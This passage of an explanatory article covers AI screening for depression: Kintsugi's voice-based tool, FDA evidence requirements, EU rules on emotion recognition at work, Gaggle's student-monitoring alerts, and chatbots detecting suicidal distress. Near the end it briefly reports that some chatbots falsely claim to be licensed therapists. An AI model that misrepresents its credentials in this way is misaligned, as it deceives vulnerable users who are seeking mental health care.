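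The case for requiring an interview study is strong. Kintsugi's published accuracy, which measured agreement with a questionnaire, was lower than the PHQ-9's, and the tool missed about four in ten of the men with high scores. Software that runs in the background can make the same mistake on millions of calls, and patients who don't know it is running cannot question the result. Chang described the tool as working in any language, but the pivotal trial enrolled only English speakers. *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* (Zabalza-Zudaire, Sayar-Beristain et al., 2026) notes that research on voice and depression still includes too few patients who speak other languages.

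Innolitics proposes a compromise in which companies do a smaller study before authorisation and commit to collecting much more evidence afterwards. The later evidence would help show whether the tool's performance drifts and how well it works for patients unlike those in the original trial. It would be less useful for finding missed cases, because patients who screen negative usually have no further examination that could show the tool was wrong. The FDA could accept a smaller first study only if the company also paid for interviews with a random sample of these patients.

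Faster review might not have saved the company. Innolitics lists several digital health companies that failed after authorisation, including Pear Therapeutics, which had three authorised products when it filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Insurers wanted evidence that the products worked and saved money in ordinary practice, but the companies had spent most of their funds on getting authorised.

### Tools outside health care

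Kintsugi's released model is now available outside clinics, so a call centre could download it and score its own staff. Kintsugi says on the download page that the labels came from depression and anxiety questionnaires and that the speech was mostly American English. The company published model scores so that users can choose their own cut-offs. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open-source releases often lack the record of training and safety testing that regulators expect.

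Chang considers underuse a more realistic risk than misuse, because the organisations with the strongest incentives to abuse the tool face the highest barriers to deploying it. In some places that is true of employers. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as voice, in workplaces and schools, with a narrow exception for medical and safety reasons. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the exception does not cover systems for detecting burnout or depression at work. However, the ban does not apply to systems that analyse only the content of written messages, so many text-based tools are left to data protection and employment law. In the US, disability law limits employers' medical enquiries, but employees who don't know they are being screened are unlikely to complain.

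Many US school districts already use software such as Gaggle, which scans what students write on school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers. It raises the same problem of false flags as depression screening, although it does not estimate depression. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in the Lawrence, Kansas, school district. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 were false alarms from homework.

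One useful alert in three may be acceptable if a counsellor who knows the student reads the message first. But students have no real choice about using a school account, and the alerts go to school officials, not clinicians. The district also cannot tell from the officials' judgements how many students in trouble the software missed. A school that uses such software should tell students exactly what it scans, send alerts to trained staff, keep alerts out of disciplinary files and delete false ones.

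Chatbots detect distress on a much larger scale. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. OpenAI trains its models to recognise such conversations and direct people to crisis lines, and it can alert parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's. These measures respond to what a user has written and do not require a diagnosis, so they are easier to justify than a hidden depression score.

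Chatbot companies still lack most of the safeguards that a clinic could offer. They have no medical history for the user, usually no clinician who can call, and no way to learn whether the person reached help. Some chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists, as the researchers William Agnew and Desmond Ong told the FDA's advisers. Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, said at the same meeting that it repeatedly tells users that Ash cannot diagnose and that they should also use professional care. The advice to use professional care is of little use to someone who turned to the chatbot because they could not get it.
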